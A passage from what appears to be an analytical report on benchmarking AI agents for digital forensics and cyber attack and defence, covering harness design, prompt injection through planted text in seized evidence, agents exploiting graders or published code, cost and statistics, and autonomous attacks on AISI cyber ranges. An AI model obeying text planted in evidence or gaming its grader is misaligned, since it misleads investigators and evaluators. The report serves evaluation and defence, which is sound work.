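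SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* describes the usual design. The agent can read the evidence but not write to it, and it has a list of approved tools instead of a command line. The harness rejects any finding that doesn't point to a real artefact. It also links the log entries with hashes, so that later changes are easy to detect. The hashes would not expose a result that the agent had falsified before the harness recorded it.

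The judges first ran the entries on real case data. In the second round, they tried to make the agents alter the systems under investigation, and almost all of the 123 entries prevented it. SANS attributes this to restrictions in the code rather than instructions that the model might ignore. The fifth-placed entry, Protocol SIFT++, refused all 14 destructive requests in its tests, and the evidence's hash did not change.

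Before naming the winners, judges reran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen and traced the findings back to the original artefacts. This is a good safeguard against harnesses that work only on familiar cases, and most benchmarks in this field lack one. One judge ran the winning entry, Mulder, on a separate test disk, where it identified 119 of 143 artefacts of the compromise (83%).

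A finding can cite a real file and still be wrong, so SANS goes too far when it describes fabrication as effectively ruled out. Protocol SIFT++ confirmed that it had found a rootkit, a kind of malware that hides itself, and later withdrew the claim. Another finalist withdrew four false findings. The judges rightly valued these corrections, but the rule about real artefacts had not prevented the mistakes.

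SANS also has a stake in the results, since it distributes the winning harnesses with its own free forensic software. It gives inconsistent estimates of how long the same work would take a human. In one place it says an analyst would need a day for an investigation its prototype completed in 14 minutes, and in another it says a week or longer.

### Text in the evidence that influences the model

Read-only access prevents the agent from changing the evidence, but text in the evidence can still affect what the agent does. A suspect controls much of what is on a seized device and may have written some of it for whoever examines it. A human examiner would recognise such a note as evidence, but a language model receives both its instructions and the evidence as text, and may mistake the note for an instruction.

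*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, October 2026) showed that planted text could change the conclusions of several small models. When a model had permission to write files or use the network, the text could also affect its actions. Larger models were less susceptible. The study is a proof of concept that didn't measure how often this happens or test the large commercial models that lead most forensic benchmarks. In one run, the model considered that the text might be an attack and obeyed it anyway, so a model that can recognise hostile text won't necessarily resist it.

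Breitinger and colleagues recommend several safeguards:

- Give the agent as few permissions as possible, with read-only evidence and a single case folder for its notes.
- Cut off the network, or allow only the local services that the work requires.
- Have the software mark everything from the evidence as untrusted data, which is stronger than telling the model once in its instructions.
- Check beforehand, with a harmless test instruction, whether text in the evidence can steer this particular set-up.
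- Let the model view images directly, so that it doesn't have to rely on text about them.

They tested only the last of these, and it corrected the conclusion for one of two models. This is also an example of how restricted tools can limit a model. One of the models could interpret images, but its forensic software passed on only text.

Limiting permissions and closing the network protect the investigator's computer, but evidence can still mislead the model into a wrong conclusion. Asking a person to approve each action is also weak protection, because people tire of the requests and may choose to allow everything. Reviewing the final report helps only if the reviewer also looks at the evidence that misled the model. Breitinger and colleagues therefore advise treating the model's output as a hypothesis to verify.

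No known benchmark measures whether hostile text in the evidence affects a forensic conclusion, so a high score on existing benchmarks does not show that an agent would resist such text. Find Evil came closest with its second-placed entry, TRUDI, which checked the evidence and rejected false leads, but those leads were in its briefing rather than in the evidence.

LLM judges may be vulnerable too, because the reports they grade can quote the hostile text. Ding and colleagues avoid this by grading only with conventional software. Written forensic reports are harder to grade this way, but APTInvestBench does it for part of the grade by automatically checking the records a report cites.

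### What a benchmark report should disclose

Readers learn very little from a phrase such as "highly isolated", as OpenAI's first account shows. Published reports contain better examples, though none covers everything.

| What to disclose | Published example |
|---|---|
| What the isolation can withstand | Ding and colleagues say that theirs is meant for accidental and opportunistic access |
| What the agent can reach on the network | Ding and colleagues name the permitted types of service, log all requests and test the isolation while it is running |
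| Which safeguards were switched off | AISI states that it disabled the developers' filters against cyberattacks |
| Whether the tasks have a solution | Ding and colleagues' reference solutions solve all 136 tasks |
| Whether the evidence changed | SANS Institute reports that the hash was unchanged after attempts to tamper with it |
| How the logs were reviewed | CAISI describes its search, gives the number of cases for each model and warns that it may have missed some |
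| How many runs went out of bounds | AISI reports 10 of 122 |

Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that their grading software had unrestricted internet access and that they did some runs on an earlier set of machines. They tried three ways of exploiting the grader. None solved a task, but a meaningless health check passed one stage of the grading. A forensic benchmark could run a similar test by submitting a report that only repeats the alerts.

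If a review of the logs finds unintended solutions, the report should give the score with and without them. CAISI points out that counting them penalises models that keep to the intent of the task.

Disclosure can also help agents cheat, as the ExploitGym agents did using the published paper and code. To limit this risk, Ding and colleagues explain the rules but keep most of the checks secret. They release about 30 tasks with full solutions and grade submissions for the others themselves. However, outsiders can't check a secret answer key for mistakes.

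## Comparing models fairly: harness, budget, repeats and cost

Two teams can test the same model on the same benchmark and get very different scores, because a score can depend on the harness and the budget as well as the model. In ABF-Bench, GPT-5.5 found 47% of the movements of stolen money when run in the Codex harness and 75% when run in the researchers' own harness.

### Separating the model from its harness

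Most measurements of how the harness affects a model's score come from programming tests, which are easy to grade. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one harness and 34.9% in another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% and 55.4% in two different harnesses.

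Other researchers found smaller differences. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report that changing the harness moved a model's success rate by at most eight percentage points, but altered the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses and found that the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the model 2.7%. Both shares are small because most of the variation comes from the tasks and from chance. If half the runs succeeded, a harness's success rate would typically differ from the average by about three percentage points, and a model's by about eight.

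How much the harness matters probably depends on how well it suits the model and the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% on a benchmark when researchers connected it with minimal effort and 73.4% when they connected it fully. It also found that which of two harnesses is better can change with the model, so a gain measured on one model can't simply be added to another's score.

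A comparison of models is fair when they all have the same harness, tools, instructions, evidence, limits and grader. A comparison of harnesses should keep the model and its settings fixed, and preferably be repeated with a second model. Wang and colleagues made both comparisons in APTInvestBench, running 11 models in Codex and then one model, MiniMax-M3, in four harnesses.

Even a shared harness can favour some models. Codex is OpenAI's own product, and OpenAI's models took the top three places in that comparison. They may be better investigators, but a second harness would have been a useful check. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing models in several harnesses for this reason. It measured how closely model rankings agreed across harnesses, and the scores ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement.

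It can also be hard to separate the AI's contribution from that of the conventional software it uses. Parsing tools turn a raw disk or memory dump into readable lists of files, programs and connections, and they may reveal the decisive clue before the model does anything. *DFIR+AI 2026 Challenge Winners* describes a contest run by Cyber Triage, a forensic software vendor, that drew 12 examples of investigators using AI. The judges found it hard to tell what came from the AI and what came from the parsing tools. In one entry, Claude worked through Cyber Triage's software, which itself uses other memory-analysis tools. Another entrant checked the AI's answers against a file produced by the same software, so any error in the software could have appeared in both.

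The AI's contribution was clearer when Claude wrote its own program to read a drone's files. From four files, it placed the drone over the Strait of Hormuz, where the drone had never flown. It got the location right with the full set of more than 80.

A benchmark can measure what the AI adds by also running the tools without it. The fixed workflow that Amouyal and colleagues used in LEGION comes close to this baseline, although a language model still wrote its reports.

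### What a correct answer costs

*Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 study by Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, adds cost to the comparison. The researchers used the same harness for offensive and defensive work. For offense, they used 39 Cybench challenges. For defense, they used the first Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a public competition from the log-analysis company Splunk, with 31 questions worth 10,300 points. The questions cover two incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. A wrong answer reveals a hint, which reduces the points for a later correct answer.

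Each model made three attempts at every challenge and question, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The harness stopped any attempt that exceeded the limit and counted it as failed. The agents were told about limits on some expensive tools but not about the overall budget.

The costs include the model's tokens and, in BOTS, paid look-ups such as $1.29 for a domain's ownership history. They exclude the log servers and the time analysts would need to check the answers, which in a SOC could easily cost more than the model.

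The table shows seven models with the same $2.10 limit. The last column gives the share of BOTS points each model earned from the question alone, with no tools or evidence.

| Model | Cybench solved (%) | Cost per solved challenge | BOTS points (%) | Cost per 1,000 points | BOTS tool calls | BOTS points without tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1 | $1.16 | 81.0 | $6.76 | 1,481 | 54.9 |
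| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4 | $1.45 | 73.0 | $5.79 | 4,450 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5 | $1.31 | 83.7 | $3.44 | 1,867 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2 | $3.18 | 93.9 | $2.98 | 603 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8 | $1.43 | 92.1 | $3.55 | 1,567 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4 | $0.42 | 91.4 | $4.70 | 1,357 | 50.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0 | – | 88.4 | $3.52 | 309 | 14.6 |

Ranking the models on BOTS by cost per point instead of points changes the order. Luna rises from fifth to second, while Sol falls from third to fifth. Opus 4.8 is first on both measures, although it was the most expensive of these models per solved Cybench challenge. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost almost twice as much per BOTS point as Opus, partly because it made seven times as many tool calls.

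Cost per success is misleading without the success rate. Sol looks cheapest on Cybench because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts, and refusing costs almost nothing. Fable refused all 117 of its attempts.

The published costs per solved challenge also appear to be about three times too high. Opus spent $94.58 on Cybench, or $2.43 per challenge, which is above the per-attempt limit of $2.10. The total must therefore cover all three attempts at each challenge, but the researchers divided it by the average number of challenges solved in one attempt. This doesn't affect the order of the models, since each made three attempts.

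To estimate the effect of a smaller budget, the researchers rescored the completed runs of four models, counting any attempt that cost more than $0.80 as failed. Because the agents hadn't known their budget, this should be close to the result of a real limit. On Cybench, the score of an earlier Opus run fell from 74.4% to 55.6%, DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 86.3% to 76.1%, and GPT-5.5's only from 94.0% to 91.5%. Opus trailed DeepSeek by 12 percentage points with the larger budget and by about 20 with the smaller one.

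Kassianik and colleagues' results give only limited support to their conclusion that extra spending helps less in defensive work. In BOTS, the larger budget raised Opus's score by 2.6 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's not at all, but it raised GPT-5.5's by 6.9 points, compared with 2.6 on Cybench. Opus also had little room to improve, since it earned 91.3% of the points with the smaller budget. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit to $4.20 raised its score by only 0.9 points, but 14 of its 93 attempts ran into a separate limit of 250 messages.

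They also attribute good BOTS scores to disciplined use of tools. Memory is another possible explanation, because the competition's data has been public for years. Without seeing any evidence, Opus earned half the points, and three-quarters when it was given the official answers to earlier questions. It may have needed few searches because it already knew much of the case. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because Fable made even fewer tool calls and earned only 14.6% of the points from the questions alone.

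Small differences in value for money may also be due to chance. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined the trade-off between cost and accuracy on seven agent benchmarks. In 27 of the 35 comparisons between adjacent best-value systems, the data did not show whether the difference was real.

### One success in ten attempts

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the score also depends on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. In *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026), Hack The Box tested ten models on ten web-attack challenges, with ten attempts at each. The company sells security training and a platform for testing AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such comparisons. But the test's design is sound because every model had the same agent code, tools, instructions and 100-turn limit.

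Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one of the hard challenges once. Its average success on that challenge was therefore 10%, but a benchmark that required only one success would give it full credit. Bjarnason and colleagues define a measure that covers the cases in between, called pass@*k*. If a model succeeds in *c* of *m* attempts, the chance that *k* of those attempts, chosen at random, include at least one success is

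pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For Sonnet's one success in ten, pass@1 is 10%, pass@5 is 50% and pass@10 is 100%. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, another vendor's benchmark, uses the best of three attempts, so its scores can't be compared with averages.

One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence that Sonnet was better than the models that had no successes. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

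Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds makes sense for an attacker who can try again and will know when an attempt has worked. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the AI security evaluation company Irregular, describes a challenge that a model solved in only 1.7% of runs. At $3.81 per run, the model still succeeded once for every $224 spent, on average.

An investigator with ten conflicting reports has no flag to check them against. In forensics, the average success rate (pass@1) and the chance that all *k* attempts succeed (pass^*k*) are therefore more useful than the chance that at least one does (pass@*k*). In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Someone who saw only the pass@5 figure might think the agent could be relied on for half the tasks.

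Repeating the whole benchmark shows how much a score varies by chance. The same researchers ran each agent ten times on 500 programming tasks, and each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choice of words, was set to zero. Scores on small benchmarks vary more. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become almost seven points on 25 similar ones.

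### How much 25 cases can show

Suppose an agent solves 15 of 25 independent cases, a success rate of 60%. The standard error, which measures how far such a rate typically falls from the true one, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 25) ≈ 0.098.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 41% to 79%. Scores of 12 and 18 solved cases would both fall within it.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. It recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 41% to 77%. The choice matters more when the score is near 0% or 100%. If the agent solved all 25 cases, the usual formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail, while the Wilson interval would run from 87% to 100%.

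More attempts at the same cases help only up to a point, because how the agent would do on other cases remains uncertain. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example where the chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. With 25 such questions and one attempt at each, the confidence interval would be about 20 points either side of the score. Four attempts at each would reduce that to 14 points, and no number of attempts could bring it below 11.

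More questions about the same cases, like SIABENCH's 229 questions about 25 incidents, have a similar limit. Statisticians allow for the dependence between them with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of questions per incident and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same incident. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ones. SIABENCH has about nine questions per incident. If ρ were 0.3, its 229 questions would be worth about 66 independent ones, and if ρ were 1, they would be worth only 25.

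Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of 0.74 between variants of the same maths problem, but only about 0.03 between programming tasks from the same software project. Forensic questions probably fall between the two. The score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems were built from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were built from ten. In the ten-template case, 95% intervals calculated as if the problems were independent contained the true score only about half the time.

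When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question gives a more precise result than comparing their totals, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. In BOTS, the intervals for Opus 4.8 (82.7% to 99.5%) and GPT-5.5 (64.1% to 96.4%) overlap considerably, but the paired comparison puts Opus ahead by 0.9 to 27.4 points.

Even that lead is less certain than it looks, because the calculation treats the 31 questions as independent. They come from only two incidents, and 23 of them build on earlier answers. The agents received the official earlier answers, so one mistake didn't automatically cause the next, but a model that happened to suit one incident could still gain on many questions at once. It would take more incidents to rank the models reliably as investigators, because statistical analysis can't correct for this afterwards. Qiu calculated intervals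 by resampling whole software projects, and when the tasks came from only two projects, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time.

### What to look for in a results table

- **Model version.** The name alone is not enough. Kassianik and colleagues reran the three GPT-5.6 models later in July, after OpenAI had verified their account. Sol's Cybench score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, while all three models lost 12 to 14 points in BOTS for reasons the study can't identify. The date of a run therefore matters as well as the account type.
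- **Effort setting.** This controls how much a model reasons before it acts. High effort raised GPT-5.5's BOTS score only from 81.0% to 81.4%, but increased the cost by 14%.
- **Turn and token limits.** A limit of 100 turns favours models that do more in each turn, and a limit in dollars favours cheap ones. If a model never solved a task, Irregular recommends stating how much the testers spent before they stopped.
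- **Number of runs.** The table should say whether a score is the average, the best of several attempts or a single run, and how many separate incidents it covers.
- **Excluded failures.** MiniMax M3 scored 76.5% on Cybench with six connection and other technical failures counted against it. Leaving them out would have raised its score to about 81%.
- **Human baseline.** It matters who the humans were and whether they faced the same task. Anthropic reports that Claude placed 297th of 10,460 teams in a 2025 competition, but the contest was aimed at high-school students, and almost 4,000 of the teams solved nothing. In a defensive contest that year, Claude came tenth of 28, but the organisers attacked it less aggressively than they attacked the human teams.

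## What the scores say about attack and defence

A benchmark score describes what an agent did in one test. To treat it as a measure of what the agent could do to a real organisation, or for one, a reader has to accept several further claims:

- The agent solved the tasks itself instead of remembering or finding the answers.
- It would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind.
- Real networks resemble the simulated ones, including the people who watch them and respond.
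- Whoever uses the agent will have about the same budget, harness, safeguards and human help as the testers had.

Each claim can be wrong, and a score can either overstate or understate an agent's ability. It overstates ability if the agent already knew the answers, if the tasks were unusually easy or if nobody defended the network. It understates ability if the agent ran out of tokens or had no skilled person to steer it. Lowering every score as a precaution would therefore make some of them less accurate.

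### From ten steps to a whole attack

AISI measures attack ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a long attack on its own. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a corporate network with a 32-step attack and an industrial control system with a seven-step attack. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

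The best single run completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly six hours to get that far and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the run covered only about 43% of the work. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. A 59% gain would turn 9.8 steps into 15.6. Using a larger budget takes money but no skill, so a low score on a small budget is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

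Newer models soon did better. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate range, The Last Ones. In tests published in May, AISI found that a newer version completed that range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. These results don't prove that Mythos was the better attacker, because the Wilson intervals for The Last Ones (31% to 83% for Mythos and 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5) overlap a good deal.

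AISI's forecasts became outdated just as quickly. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend.

### A network without a planted weakness

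AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the main difference from The Last Ones is that the designers strengthened the security controls and did not plant a route for the agent to find. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

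The agents' goal was to gain control of the Windows systems in the research department, and they received no advice on how to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

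The agents probably did not get these results from memory, because the network was new, nobody had planted a solution, and the agents had no internet access. AISI also saw them form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The agents' success rate on other networks is harder to estimate. AISI ran the test 12 times on one network, which is like testing agents on one forensic case 12 times. The agents succeeded in all 12 runs, giving a Wilson interval of 76% to 100% for their success rate on that network alone.

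Several conditions made the attack easier than AISI had intended. A configuration error gave the agents more initial access to internal systems. The designers had switched off one group of Windows protections because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network is easier to navigate than a larger one but offers fewer ways in.

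AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might have achieved more with a better harness, a bigger budget or a human partner. That is fair for this environment but less convincing for real networks, because the agents had a head start in the tests and nobody was trying to stop them.

### When somebody is watching

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice alerts and respond. AISI acknowledges that the earlier ranges lacked both active defenders and defensive tools, and that an agent was not penalised for setting off an alert. An agent could therefore get full marks by trying a hundred noisy methods until one worked, even though a real security team might have disconnected it after the second.

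An exercise with human teams gives some idea of how much defenders matter. A red team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attacked a government organisation and a water company at the same time with the same playbook. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the water company's staff disconnected affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the government organisation, thousands of false alarms buried the real alerts and nobody responded.

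Accounts of how the exercise ended differ. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the water company stopped the attempts from going further, whereas IntelFusions says the red team eventually controlled the Windows networks of both organisations. Both could be right if the organisers let the exercise continue after the defenders had stopped the first attempts. Either way, the same attackers using the same methods met very different resistance from the two organisations. An attack success rate therefore depends on the defenders as well as the attacker, and on an undefended range it measures how often attacks succeed when no one responds to them.

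Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on separate groups of short challenges. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52% on evasion, or avoiding notice, which is practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If these challenges are a good guide, the newer model improved least at evasion, the skill that matters most against a live defender.

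### What the developers and their testers report

Developers release each major model with a system card, which describes the model's tests and known risks. OpenAI's card of 17 November 2026 rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. One criterion is whether a model can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating.

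A rating of this kind shows that a model has crossed a threshold, not how often it succeeds. It also describes what the model can do without its safeguards, which AISI had disabled. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI limits help with higher-risk security work in the public version and reserves a more permissive one for approved users. A benchmark run through an ordinary account would therefore probably produce a much lower attack score, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench.

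The choice of tasks can hide progress or exaggerate it. Irregular's score for simulated network attacks rose only from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, because Sol's score left little room for improvement. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that on FrontierCyber, a harder set from Irregular, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86, about two and a half times as many.

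Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This result is hard to compare with AISI's findings, with which it seems to conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two sets of targets have little in common. OpenAI's own tests show how much the details of a target matter. In one test, Astra needed 29 hours for its first success, and the investigators then discovered that the tested software lacked some of the protections in the released product. Astra adapted its attack to the released version in another 12 hours. If nobody had checked, the first result would have overstated the model's ability, although the conclusion held in this case.

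Harnesses complicate attack rankings, as they do forensic ones. The consulting firm Booz Allen scored 18 models on simulated break-ins. Claude Mythos led with 80, ahead of Grok 4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46, while Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that pairing Sonnet with inexpensive attack software undermined the ranking. A low score for a model on its own can therefore understate the threat it poses when paired with such software.

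### Do models attack better than they defend?

Simbian argues that models are better at attack than defence. It compares results such as the 3.8% of malicious events found in the Cyber Defense Benchmark with the high scores that models now reach in attack tests. This is easy to dispute on the numbers alone, because defensive scores vary widely with the test. The best model in SecRespond, for example, earned 79% for detection.

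A better argument for the claim comes from the nature of the work. In September 2026, David Chismon of the NCSC argued that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises the reasoning. Automated tools do well when success is clear. An attacker knows at once whether an exploit has worked, but a defender often can't tell whether an action has helped. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each of the defender's steps.

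This argument is more about deployment than ability. A model equally skilled at attack and defence would still be more useful to an attacker who can let it run unattended than to a defender who can't. The argument is also weaker for forensics, where an agent usually works on a copy of the evidence and can't break anything by being wrong, though someone may later act on a mistaken report.

*Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions*, a 2025 account of Anthropic's contest entries, adds Anthropic's version of an old saying: an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. The saying is also the reason the percentages can't be compared. If an attacker has *n* independent attempts, each with a probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is

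1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a defender has to find *m* traces and recognises each with probability *q*, the chance of finding them all is

*q*ᵐ.

Suppose an attacking agent succeeds in 10% of attempts and a defending agent recognises 90% of traces. If the attacker gets ten attempts, it will break in 65% of the time. If the attack leaves 20 traces, the defender will find all of them only 12% of the time. A table comparing 65% with 12% would make the attacker look far stronger, although the defender is much more reliable on each trace than the attacker is on each attempt.

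The rules can just as easily favour the defence. An agent that gets each step of an attack right 90% of the time and cannot retry will complete a 32-step attack only 3% of the time. A defender that has a 10% chance of recognising each of 20 traces, and needs only one to raise the alarm, will raise it 88% of the time. The old saying fairly describes getting into a network, but once inside, the intruder has to avoid every mistake that somebody might notice.

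These figures illustrate the problem but are not estimates, because real attempts and traces are not independent. They show that a fair comparison would need a single standard for both sides, such as whether the intruder reached the goal before the defender stopped the attack.

### Testing both sides together

Live contests come closest to such a standard. In a regional student competition in March 2025, Claude defended a network against a human red team for 16 hours and finished sixth of nine. Anthropic reports that Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services. But Claude didn't have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras, so the comparison was not quite equal.

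Claude also had trouble that no attacker had caused. One of its servers played an aquarium animation whenever anyone logged in. The text pictures of fish, which a person would have ignored, filled the model's memory. The harness then summarised them, and Claude forgot that it had been trying to log in. Today's models and harnesses would probably cope better, but a defensive score can still reflect an obstacle like this rather than weak security skills.

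*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines existing and new tests in five categories: flag contests, attack-and-defence contests, cyber ranges, knowledge questions and the handling of personal data. In the attack-and-defence contests, an agent has to repair its own vulnerable services and keep them available while it attacks its opponents' services. An agent would fail if it shut everything down to be safe or if it only attacked.

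The 2025 models scored about 70% on the knowledge questions and 20% to 40% in the attack-and-defence contests. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowing about security does not imply being able to attack or defend. That is plausible, but the gap between the percentages is poor evidence for it, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, which wouldn't work in a contest. A stronger test would be whether the models that score highest on the knowledge questions also do best in the contests.

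Their finding on harnesses matters more for comparing attack and defence. A good match between model and harness changed performance in these contests by a factor of up to 2.6. The team is from Alias Robotics, which develops its own harness and so has an interest in showing that harnesses matter, but plenty of other evidence supports the finding.

CyberStrike tests attack and defence separately but under the same general rules. Turing's *Announcing CyberStrike* (2026) describes 200 tasks, of which 120 are defensive, 68 offensive and only 12 forensic. Six models each attempted every task three times in the same harness. A run earns credit only if a program accepts the whole result. The table gives the average percentage of successful runs.

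| Model | All tasks | Defensive | Offensive | Forensic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5 | 33 | 33 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.7 | 31 | 23 | 22 |
| Grok 4.5 | 18.8 | 16 | 26 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | 11.8 | 15 | 5 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10.0 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.8 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The scores don't suggest that models generally attack better than they defend, since only Grok scored higher on offence. However, Turing could have reversed that result by choosing easier attack tasks or harder repairs, so Sol's two scores of 33% don't show that it is equally good at both. The differences between models are more informative. Grok did better than Opus on offence and much worse on defence, and because both attempted identical tasks, the overall difficulty of either set can't explain this. Kassianik and colleagues found a similar split in their cost comparison, where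 Opus 4.8 scored higher on the defensive questions than on the offensive challenges and GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Whether AI favours attackers may depend partly on which model each side uses.

The standards for attack and defence still differ within CyberStrike. An attacking agent has to produce one attack that works again when the grader resets the target, while a defending agent has to close every relevant route and leave legitimate uses intact. GPT-5.5 Cyber failed one repair task three times because a cookie was missing security settings, although its partial scores were between 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The grading is just as strict about attacks that can't be reproduced, which account for 59% of the failures on offensive tasks.

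Most of the defensive tasks require the agent to repair software, so they test the work of a developer far more than that of a SOC. In 36 forensic runs per model, first-placed Opus succeeded eight times and third-placed Sol five, a difference of three runs. Turing classes 97.4% of the forensic failures as incomplete evidence or reports. In some of these failures, the agent reconstructed the incident broadly correctly but left out a required event or ATT&CK technique.

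The two Gemini models refused 494 of their 1,200 runs, mostly on offensive tasks. Turing leaves refusals out of the scores, so these models' offensive figures come from far fewer tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash's overall score of 10.0% is higher than its score on any of the three types of task, so the published figures contain either an error or an unexplained change of method. Turing sells training data and benchmarks to AI developers, so it benefits when a new test leaves room for improvement, but the raw task set is public and others can rerun it.

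### What a forensic score says about offence

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that the capabilities that help defenders find and repair flaws can also help attackers exploit them. Forensic skill is also dual use, though less obviously, because an agent that can work out from logs what an intruder did must know how attacks unfold and which actions leave traces. An intruder could use the same knowledge to choose methods that leave fewer traces, or to make sense of an unfamiliar network after breaking in.

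A high forensic score is some evidence that an agent has knowledge useful in an attack, but not that it could carry one out. The intruder in a forensic case has already found the flaw, made the exploit work and dealt with whatever went wrong, so the agent only has to recognise the result. The material it examines also does not change, whereas an attacker has to act on systems that can respond, crash or lock the account.

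A low forensic score is even weaker evidence about an agent's ability to attack than a high one, because an agent can lose points for incomplete citations, a badly formatted report or a refusal. In CyberStrike, Grok 4.5 was second of six on offence and fifth on forensics, while GPT-5.5 Cyber was fifth on offence and second on forensics. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.26, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With six models and 12 forensic tasks, the true relationship could be much stronger or absent. But anyone who had used the forensic scores to decide which models needed the tightest restrictions would have picked the wrong ones.

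The practical approach is to test each ability directly. A developer who wants to know whether a model could break into a company should look at attack ranges and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Forensic benchmarks are useful to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with an investigation.

### People working with agents

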